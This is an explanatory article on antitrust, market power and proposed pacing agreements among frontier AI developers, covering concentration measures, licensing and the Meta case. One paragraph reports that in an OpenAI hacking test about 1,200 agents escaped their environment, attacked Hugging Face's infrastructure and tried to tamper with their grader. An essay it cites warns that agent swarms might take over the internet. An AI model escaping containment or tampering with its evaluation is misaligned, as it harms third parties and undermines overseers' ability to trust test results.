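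ICLE's figures are less conclusive than they look. Google can promote Gemini to billions of users, so Gemini's growth does not show that a newcomer could have grown as much. If the traffic figures count only visits to chatbot websites, as such rankings usually do, they also miss people who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp.

Barnett does want governments to act on copyright. Without enforceable rights, AI developers have little reason to pay writers and artists, and Barnett expects investment in high-quality work to fall. Enforcing those rights could itself reduce competition. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per work. Küsters and Kullas warn that smaller developers may be unable to afford licensing costs that the leaders can.

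### Did waiting fail with search and social media?

Critics say governments already tried waiting, with bad results. The United States did not sue Google over search until 2020, after Google had led the market for well over a decade. Regulators also let Facebook buy Instagram and WhatsApp. Biden administration officials regarded this history as a warning about AI, according to Wilson Sonsini. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, said in December 2025 that many of the risks the Commission had foreseen in AI were "now beginning to materialize."

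Those who favor waiting reply that the older markets were less settled than they seemed. TikTok took users from Facebook, and its competition helped Meta win its antitrust case. The 2020 complaint against Google did not mention AI, but when the judge chose remedies in 2025, he regarded generative AI as a threat to Google's search business and rejected the government's harsher proposals. Those who favor waiting also say that authorities can still enforce existing law in the meantime. ICLE thinks the law on tying, which means making customers take one product to get another, can handle a case like WhatsApp's.

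The reply is only partly convincing about the past. Barnett cites a survey in which the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% to 32% between 2014–15 and 2022. Over the same period, the share using Instagram, which Facebook's owner had bought, rose from 52% to 62%. Google had led search for about two decades before ChatGPT appeared, much closer to the ten-year case in the example above than to the three-year one.

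The stronger reply is that AI models lack the network effects that protected those companies, though that could change. Küsters and Kullas point out that people cannot take their conversation history to another developer's assistant, and that OpenAI now lets companies such as Spotify and Expedia offer services inside ChatGPT. If users stay to keep their history and businesses join to reach them, chatbots could meet Barnett's first two conditions.

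### What the view predicts

If this view is right, new developers should keep reaching the frontier, or coming close, and investors should keep funding them. The price of a given level of capability should keep falling, even in the months after one developer pulls ahead, contrary to the "serial monopoly" argument. A leader that worsened its terms would quickly lose customers. Large companies would gain little by promoting a weak assistant through a popular product.

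This view also predicts that the lead will keep changing hands. Changes among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are weak evidence for it, because three firms with secure positions could also take turns leading. A newcomer taking the lead would be much stronger evidence, especially if it did not depend on Amazon, Google or Microsoft for money and computing power. A developer that depends on them can put pressure on other developers' prices but has less power to challenge its suppliers.

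## The case for operating licenses and agreed limits among the leading developers

Advocates of open competition welcome new frontier developers, but people who worry most about the technology itself are warier, because a developer that fears a rival may cut its safety work to stay ahead. Thorough testing delays a model's release, and the developer loses revenue during the delay, while the harm from a dangerous model would fall mostly on other people.

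In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of a race between AI developers. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins, and the winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team with c = 0.9 and s = 0.6 scores 0.3 and loses to a less capable team with c = 0.7 and s = 0.2, which scores 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 80%, twice what it would be if the more capable team had won. The researchers found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill, and that giving teams more information about one another's progress can also increase it. The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, which describes a single decisive breakthrough better than a market where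 several developers sell similar products.

If the reasoning is right, a handful of supervised developers may be safer than dozens of unsupervised ones. The government could supervise them through operating licenses, or the developers could agree among themselves how fast to develop frontier AI. Licensing would require a new law, and an agreement among developers may violate the Sherman Act.

### From a licensing agency to "pacing"

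In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new federal agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licenses of developers that broke its safety standards. He wanted to exempt start-ups and open-source projects below that level. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval to release AI models would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

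Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. At the time, he thought slowing AI down made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By June 2026 he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying framework would require developers to publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. According to The Decoder, the framework included a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies could not shop for the most lenient one.

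President Trump's executive order that month was milder. It asked developers to submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

Two events in July strengthened the case for slowing down. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. During an OpenAI test of hacking skills, about 1,200 AI agents escaped their isolated environment. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, and tried to tamper with the system grading them, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

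On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly, citing the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build its own successors. Amodei warned that a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that the essay does not explain how Amodei reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test.

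The essay proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside inspectors, from groups such as the nonprofit METR, would get the same access as employees and check that a developer keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

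The middle step raises the antitrust problem. Holland & Knight says it could include caps on the computing power used in training and limits on using AI to improve AI. Developers might also agree on checkpoints. For instance, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass set safety tests before its developer trained it further. Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express.

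In the essay, Amodei called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective method, better than a private pact, because it would bind companies that refused to cooperate. Voluntary standards were to fill the gap while Congress worked on a law.

### What the other developers endorsed

Altman agreed the same day that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops Grok, wrote only that "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither statement endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) describes all three as endorsing "variations" of the proposal.

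OpenAI soon disagreed with Amodei about the waiver. On September 14 Altman said the company did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or for legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and that the three did not need a waiver to talk about safety. That leaves open whether they would need one to agree on a slower pace.

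*An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not want to join a pact. He did sign the accord that Trump and the heads of Google, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI announced at the end of September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* lists its four layers of control as internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. The signers also agreed to meet and set safety standards. The quoted terms include no limit on pace, and Trump had already rejected a slowdown. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

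### What competitors may already share

A developer that slows down on its own does not violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers only agreements. The law also allows a good deal of cooperation among rivals. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical material, such as the signature of an attack or a way to block it, and not prices, output or business plans. A legal analysis published by Mondaq presents the statement as a useful model for AI developers that want to warn one another about vulnerabilities, malicious users and incidents.

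Congress gave firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. The act expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed an extension through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill.

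For anything less familiar, companies can describe their plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter does not stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing, although a court may find it persuasive. Companies have little other guidance. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry on new ones in February 2026, but had not issued a replacement by the summer, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. ICLE asked them to protect research collaborations below a 25% market share. A collaboration among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably not qualify, since their combined share of business spending on models is far higher.

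Agreed limits on pace or release are harder to defend. Courts treat a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal per se, like price-fixing, whatever its effects. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, they weigh its benefits and harms under the "rule of reason". Holland & Knight thinks a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. It says an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" would look very different from joint investment in safety research by companies that set their own schedules.

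Precedent is especially unfavorable to the race argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society defended by saying that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh that claim because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, so an industry may not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who say that racing makes them careless would be making much the same argument. Informal approval from officials would not protect them either, since the Court held in a 1940 oil price-fixing case that companies do not gain immunity just because government employees knew of a scheme and tolerated it.

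| What the developers do | Likely position under US antitrust law |
|---|---|
| Share attack signatures, vulnerabilities and defenses | Usually safe |
| Test models or research safety together | Usually judged under the rule of reason |
| Tell each other release dates or training budgets | Risky, and possible evidence of an agreement |
| Agree to cap training or delay releases | Possibly illegal per se |
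| Slow down independently | Lawful |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits the damages that members of a registered joint research venture may owe. It would help a joint safety laboratory more than an agreement on the pace of development, because it generally excludes promises to restrict the members' other research. Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for a waiver. EU law exempts some agreements that bring technical progress and benefit consumers, but since 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves whether they qualify.

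### "Moat-digging"

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said the request made "all of my alarm bells go off" because the companies were asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He also said the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging." Regulation would keep newcomers out, and the exemption would let the established firms coordinate.

Officials from the previous administration also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said existing law covered dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said antitrust law does not prohibit genuine safety collaboration, and that AI companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, took a similar position but promised a meeting to any developer with a specific concern,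 and the department is reportedly considering new guidance.

These replies are stronger against a waiver for sharing safety information than against a waiver for slowing down. Woodward's offer helps two developers that want to compare jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, but it leaves open whether they may both postpone a training run. Kanter does address the slowdown, arguing that a company can be careful without its rivals' agreement.

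David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, made the same point more bluntly in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly on the most capable models and could simply slow down. He added that customers already punish unpredictable models and that both companies would face huge liability for a damaging cyberattack.

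Developers have slowed down without a waiver. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training and work on its next model after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). But Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", and no developer has delayed its work nearly that long on its own. Sacks's argument works best if the two leaders are as far ahead as he says. If Google or a Chinese developer is close behind, either leader would lose its lead by pausing for long, and the field would not slow much.

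Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" could not write the rules for such an important technology. In their Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

Embedded evaluators would make it much harder for developers to cheat secretly on a pacing agreement, as cartel members often do. Amodei wants them for this reason, but making cheating harder would also make the agreement more dangerous if its members used it to protect their profits. Evaluators who report only to the government or the public would reduce this risk, since competitors would not learn one another's plans.

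The evaluators' independence is also disputed. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects Amodei's comparison of them to bank supervisors, who have influence because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and that METR received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

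### Congress and the courts

Some senators had sought an antitrust exemption for AI companies before the essay appeared. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow one in the annual defense bill earlier in the year, before negotiations over the bill. A motion to begin Senate debate on the bill failed in July, and Congress had still not passed it in late November, so no exemption had become law through it. Companies may also have wanted more than Amodei's essay suggested. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says they asked Congress and regulators for a "broad" exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

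On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. Their class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and seeks triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies on press reports and public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, Altman's reply as acceptance and Lehane's remarks as confirmation. It also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their plan was legally risky. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to, given the engineers' case.

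The plaintiffs' harder task is to prove that an agreement exists. Altman promised to admit evaluators, and Lehane described talks about safety, but neither said that OpenAI had promised its rivals a slower model. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, because companies may lawfully copy one another. The suit was two days old when Stan described it, and no court had ruled on its merits. Only Congress could bar similar suits, though guidance from the Justice Department could make them easier to defend against.

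### Permission from the government

A legal limit on AI development avoids this problem, because companies that obey a statute are not making an agreement with one another. They may also lobby for the statute together. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads did not violate the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that hurt truckers.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved toward licensing at the end of November, with five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for dangers such as help with biological weapons. The other principles are embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing at the frontier. According to Hot Air, the government could block a model's training, internal use or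 release if the risk were unacceptable. Amodei does not call this a license, but a company that cannot proceed when an agency objects is in much the same position as one that needs a permit.

Amodei's proposal goes further than the bills in Congress. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's revised outline of a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

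### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

The charge that regulation protects dominant companies is older than AI, and critics often cite AT&T's long regulated monopoly. Il Foglio applies the theory of "raising rivals' costs" to Anthropic's evaluators. Under this theory, a company that voluntarily accepts a burden gains an advantage if the government then imposes it on competitors less able to bear it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs an approval process too expensive for makers of generic drugs.

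Amodei replied in a post collected by The Code that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He cited SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic supported and which he said completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027. The main duties in both fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with an enormous amount of computation. These companies must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California also requires smaller companies that train models on that scale to publish some information about them and report incidents, but few start-ups can afford to train such a model.

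The charge is weak against these two laws because of their revenue thresholds. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that had just reached the threshold and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. The smaller company would be at a disadvantage, but a trivial one compared with the cost of chips. The rules could still affect companies below the threshold if large customers demanded the same paperwork from every supplier.

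An operating license could favor large developers because approval takes time. If it takes three months, Google can rely on revenue from its other products, but a start-up with a single model has to pay its staff and rent its chips without revenue. Sacks made a version of this objection in August, when he called Amodei's plan "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driver's licenses, and predicted long queues for testing and approval, according to Fortune (2026). An agency would also have reason to be stricter with open-weight developers, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, although their models are among the cheapest alternatives to the leaders'.

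Amodei's answer is to test the most capable models more rigorously than the rest and to slow only the very best ones, leaving other developers free to catch up. This would shrink the leaders' advantage, so it is hard to see as an attempt to keep competitors out. The leaders could still benefit, because they would spend less on training and a shared limit might preserve the order among the top two or three. If a follower caught up quickly, the rule would protect the public for less time, so exempting other developers from the slowdown makes the plan fairer to newcomers but less effective against a race.

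A size threshold has a similar drawback. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but hardly any customers could train a dangerous model while staying below $500 million in revenue. Lawmakers could close that gap by basing the threshold on capability, as Anthropic's June framework eventually would, but the start-ups most likely to overtake the leaders would then need the government's permission to do so.

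## Whether any AI developer holds lasting market power

David Sacks calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly, while Barnett thinks AI leaders lose their position too quickly for it to matter. To judge between these views, an antitrust agency would first decide which products compete with one another. That decision often determines what the agency finds next, when it works out each seller's share of that market and asks whether rivals can reduce it.

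### Drawing the market

Economists usually define a market with the hypothetical monopolist test. They imagine that one firm controls a group of products and ask whether it would maximize its profit by charging about 5% more than the competitive price. In deciding *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia used pencils to explain the test. If a firm that made every pencil would gain from the higher price, pencils are a market. If too many people would buy pens instead, the market is pencils and pens.

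Suppose one firm controlled every closed frontier model and charged $10 for a job that costs $6 in computing to serve. If it raised the price to $10.50, 8% of its business would move to open-weight models. Its margin would rise from $4 to $4.50, so the increase would be profitable unless it lost more than about 11% of its sales. Closed models would therefore be a market of their own. But if serving the job cost only $2, the margin would rise from $8 to $8.50, and losing about 6% of sales would make the increase unprofitable. The same 8% loss would then put open-weight models in the market too. The boundary of the market depends on serving costs, which developers mostly keep private.

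The starting price also affects how broad a market looks. In 1956 the Supreme Court cleared the chemical company du Pont of monopolizing cellophane, because buyers could switch to other wrapping materials. Cellophane already cost two to seven times as much as those materials, according to the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026), filed in the Meta appeal. A monopolist raises its price until customers start to leave, so finding that they would leave after another increase is little evidence that it lacks market power. Economists call overlooking this the cellophane fallacy. The opposite mistake could occur with AI. If a developer sells below cost to win customers, few will leave over a 5% price rise, and the market will look narrower than it is.

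### Measuring concentration

Once an agency has defined a market, it can summarize the sellers' shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of each seller's squared percentage share. A market with a single seller scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission's *Merger Guidelines* (2023) lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800.

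The invented example below shows how the market shares of four closed developers change when an agency decides that open-weight models compete with them and hold 30% of the wider market.

| Seller | Share, closed models only | Share, open-weight models included |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 31.5% |
| B | 25% | 17.5% |
| C | 20% | 14% |
| D | 10% | 7% |
| Ten open-weight developers | – | 3% each |
| **Index** | **3,150** | **about 1,634** |

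Including open-weight models in the market takes it from the equivalent of about three equal firms to about six, even though no customer has changed supplier. The result also depends on how many companies make the open-weight models. If one company made all of them, the wider market would score about 2,444 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. An agency would also have to decide whether the seller of an open-weight model is the developer that trained it or the many companies that host it and compete on price.

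Even in the wider market, US agencies would presume harm if C bought D. The deal would raise the index by 196 points to about 1,830, and the presumption applies when a merger adds more than 100 points and leaves the index above 1,800.

That presumption applies to mergers. In a monopolization case, a court looks at one firm's market share and what protects that share. Economists caution that high concentration can also mean the most efficient firm is winning customers, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeats this point before measuring the AI industry with this index.

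### The Meta ruling

The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The agency defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, and counted only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. Meta answered that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube. By the 2025 trial, Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts.

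Meta's expert, the economist John List, recruited 6,000 people and tracked their phones for four weeks. He then paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. They cut their use by about two-thirds and moved the most time to YouTube, followed by Meta's other app and then TikTok. Boasberg found the same pattern when apps had gone offline and when India banned TikTok.

The judge in FTC v. Meta measured market share by time spent, because most people have all the big apps and counting users would count the same people several times. Meta's share was about 30% with TikTok and YouTube included, and it was falling. Without YouTube it was 54%, which he also considered too low to show monopoly power. The Supreme Court has never found monopoly power in a firm with a share below 75%, and lower courts have generally required at least 65% or 70%.

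The FTC had offered Meta's high profits as direct proof of market power. Boasberg replied that good management or a risky investment that paid off could explain them equally well. He also held that the agency had to prove a monopoly at the time of judgment, regardless of Meta's position when it bought Instagram in 2012.

The FTC has appealed, arguing that it only had to prove a monopoly on the date it sued, which would make TikTok's growth after 2020 irrelevant, according to MediaPost's *FTC Petitions Appeals Court To Revive Monopoly Charge Against Meta*. In their brief, the economists accuse Boasberg of the cellophane fallacy. They add that one market can sit inside another, as light beer does within beer, so competition over videos does not rule out a monopoly in sharing with friends. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), which favors stronger enforcement, says the outages and the Indian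 ban were equivalent to price rises of 12% to infinity, so they cannot show how people would respond to a 5% rise.

This last criticism is fair, and Boasberg acknowledged that nothing in the record directly measured the response to a 5% change. But he also had evidence from ordinary use, since young adults had cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread. Meta filed its answer in August. *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the appeals court will hear the case in January 2027.

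The dispute over dates matters more for AI than for social media. The Meta case took five years to reach judgment, and ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026. If Boasberg's rule stands, the FTC would have to describe a developer's market as it will be at judgment, which nobody can foresee when the agency files.

### Would one developer be cheaper than two?

A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers use it. This pushes AI toward natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market at a lower total cost than two could. Serving users pushes the other way if the cost per user rises as a developer grows.

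Suppose a competitive model costs $6 billion a year to train. In the first two rows below, each task costs $1 to serve. In the last row, the cost per task rises with volume, and a developer pays 0.2 × *q*² billion dollars to serve *q* billion tasks.

| Market | Total cost with one developer | Total cost with two equal developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tasks at $1 each | $16 billion | $22 billion |
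| 60 billion tasks at $1 each | $66 billion | $72 billion |
| 10 billion tasks, serving cost rising with size | $26 billion | $22 billion |

In the small market, a second developer adds 38% to the total cost. In the large one it adds 9%, which customers might gladly pay for a choice of models and some pressure on prices. Two developers are cheaper than one only in the last row.

Electricity is the best reason to expect rising costs. Akimitsu reports that a new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, so even a rich developer cannot expand at will. But the test requires costs to rise with the firm's own size. If chips become scarce for everyone, splitting customers between two developers saves nothing. A developer that runs out of power in one state can also build in another or rent from a cloud company. Real serving costs are probably closer to the first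 two rows than to the last.

The case against natural monopoly rests mainly on the growth of the market, but it is weakened by the example's assumption that training spending stays at $6 billion. Developers choose how much to spend, and customers prefer better models. The economist John Sutton showed in the 1990s that where firms can win customers by spending more on quality or advertising, they may spend more as the market grows, and the number of sellers can stay small. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 still went to research and training.

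Theory does not settle whether the survivors would be one firm or several. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models an industry in which customers judge a developer's model against its rivals, so each advance by one developer lowers the value of the others' models, and a leader that stops investing quickly falls behind. Developers also learn from their users' feedback. If they learn from new data faster than old data loses its value, equal competitors drift apart until one takes the market, even without unfair conduct. Zhang and Zhang checked these results in a simulation, which cannot show whether real developers learn that fast, though OpenAI's losses to Anthropic suggest that the feedback effect has been weak so far.

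### Shares of what?

The AI model market looks much more concentrated by some published figures than by others. The table's indexes for business spending and chatbot visits sum the squares of only the known shares, so the true values are somewhat higher.

| What the figure counts | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Models released in 2025, by developer | – | about 490 |
| Usage through OpenRouter, July 2026 | 19% | about 1,150 |
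| Business spending on model access, 2025 | Anthropic, 40% | at least 2,770 |
| Visits to chatbots, January 2026 | ChatGPT, 65% | at least 4,225 |

Akimitsu calculated the first two. Counting releases gives a model that hardly anyone uses the same weight as GPT or Claude, so it shows that many organizations can build models but doesn't show that many can sell them. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to models from many developers, and its customers are unusually willing to shop around. Business spending is closer to what a court would want because it records what companies pay.

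No developer's share of business spending comes near the American benchmark for monopoly of 65 to 75%. ChatGPT's share of chatbot visits does come near it, but that share has fallen from about 86%, and a court following the Meta ruling would count the decline as evidence against monopoly. The court would probably also prefer to measure time spent instead of visits, because many people use more than one chatbot. In Europe, a 65% share would be above the level at which the Court of Justice presumes dominance, provided that it lasted and that chatbots were a market separate from search engines. The US and the EU could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

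The spending figures fit a market with three strong sellers better than one with a monopolist. American courts have generally rejected claims that several firms share a monopoly under section 2 of the Sherman Act. Article 102 of the EU treaty covers abuse by "one or more undertakings", and EU courts accept that a few firms can be dominant together if they behave like a single firm. A regulator would still have to show that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google behave this way, and their frequent competing launches are evidence against it.

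Concentration is much higher among the developers' suppliers. Akimitsu puts the index at 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and at 8,100 for the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the chip, where TSMC has about 90% of the market. These figures show power over AI developers, not power held by them. Cloud computing scores 1,410, below the American threshold, but the index measures only market shares, so it leaves out the switching costs that concern the European Commission in that market.

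### The lead and the price

According to Küsters and Kullas, GPT-4's early lead in the rankings had largely disappeared by November 2025. They cite market shares in AI coding of 42% for Claude and 21% for OpenAI, and report that Google's Gemini 3 did unusually well on several reasoning tests that December. These changes are good evidence that no developer had a secure lead, though the lead passed only among companies that were already large or had large backers.

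Küsters and Kullas cite a 280-fold drop between November 2022 and October 2024 in the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. For other levels of ability, estimates of the price drop range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

Falling prices are consistent with competition, but a monopolist whose costs are falling usually cuts its prices too. How far it cuts them depends on how its customers respond to price. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist passes on only half of any saving, and its price can never drop by more than half. A 280-fold fall would then be impossible without competition. But if a 1% price cut always raises sales by the same percentage, the monopolist's price falls in proportion to its cost, and the drop isn't evidence for or against competition. Regulators would need to know the developers' profit margins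 to tell these cases apart.

The price of matching an older model's ability is also weak evidence about the newest models, where any market power should be greatest. A lower price per request doesn't guarantee a lower bill either. Zhang and Zhang argue that when computing gets cheaper, companies redesign their software to use more of it, for example by having an agent check its own work several times, and that total spending rises.

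### Getting in and switching

DeepSeek made the cheapest of the well-known entries into the market. Training its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Other developers have also been able to raise money. AI start-ups raised $192.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, and the French developer Mistral reached a valuation of €11.7 billion. But serving customers on the leaders' scale requires paying for data centers, and Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom alone come to $161 billion. Entry looks fairly easy for a developer that is content to follow the frontier, but replacing a leader looks very expensive.

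Competing developers limit the leaders' market power only if customers are willing to switch to them. On some tests, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year, but Küsters and Kullas cite research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue showing that customers hardly responded. In 2025, closed models kept their 80% share of usage on OpenRouter although they cost about six times as much as open ones. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers gave up $24.8 billion in savings that year. Their estimate assumes that test scores capture what customers value, but a company may reasonably pay more for reliability, security or support when the system fails.

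Customers did eventually switch. By Akimitsu's figures, Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of OpenRouter's usage in July 2026, and American developers had 33%. If the 2025 price ratio still held, American developers would earn about three-quarters of the revenue, so the leaders seem to have lost cheap, high-volume work sooner than expensive work. They would have market power over the expensive work if its buyers had no acceptable substitute. Some buyers also refuse to use Chinese models, which leaves them fewer sellers than the index implies.

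OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's AI usage, and its customers can switch models easily. If those customers took a year or more to adopt cheaper models, a bank that has built its software around one developer and signed a long contract will probably take longer.

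## How dominant firms have met new technology

Customers who are slow to switch give a dominant company time to decide how to respond to a new technology. Economists have two well-known arguments about that response, which at first seem to contradict each other. One implies that a monopolist has less reason than anyone else to innovate, and the other that it has more.

### The replacement effect

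In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow compared a monopolist that no rival can threaten with an inventor in a competitive industry. Suppose a monopolist expects to earn $100 million in total from its old technology and would earn $130 million with a new one. Innovating is worth only $30 million to it, because the new profits replace the old ones. An outsider with the new technology would have to compete with the monopolist's old product and might earn only $50 million, but all of that would be gain because the outsider has no old profits to lose. The economist Jean Tirole later called the monopolist's weaker incentive the "replacement effect."

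Arrow's proof covered inventions that make production cheaper and have perfect patent protection. The result is less certain for new products, according to *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation. A monopolist can sell the old and new versions side by side and charge more to the customers who care most about quality, so it may gain more than an entrant selling only the new one. Gilbert concludes that competition gives the stronger incentive to innovate when sellers of the old product compete hard and the new product makes it obsolete.

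Gilbert's review found little evidence that monopoly encourages new products and some evidence that innovation does better in competitive markets. Large companies do seem to have an advantage in improving their own production, since saving one dollar per unit is worth more to a company that makes more units.

### Paying to keep a rival out

Arrow assumed that nobody but the monopolist could get the new technology. Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, the monopolist and a newcomer compete for the patent, and whoever spends more gets it.

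In the example above, suppose that competition from the newcomer would cut the monopolist's profits to $40 million. The monopolist would now earn $130 million with the patent and $40 million without it, so it would pay up to $90 million for the patent. The newcomer would pay at most $50 million, so the monopolist would win the patent and remain a monopolist.

A monopolist can outbid a newcomer for a new technology because competition shrinks the total profit. For example, the two companies might together earn $90 million, while a monopolist with the new technology would earn $130 million. The advantage disappears if the new technology is so good that the old one becomes worthless. The newcomer could then earn the whole $130 million and leave the monopolist with nothing, so each would pay up to $130 million for the technology.

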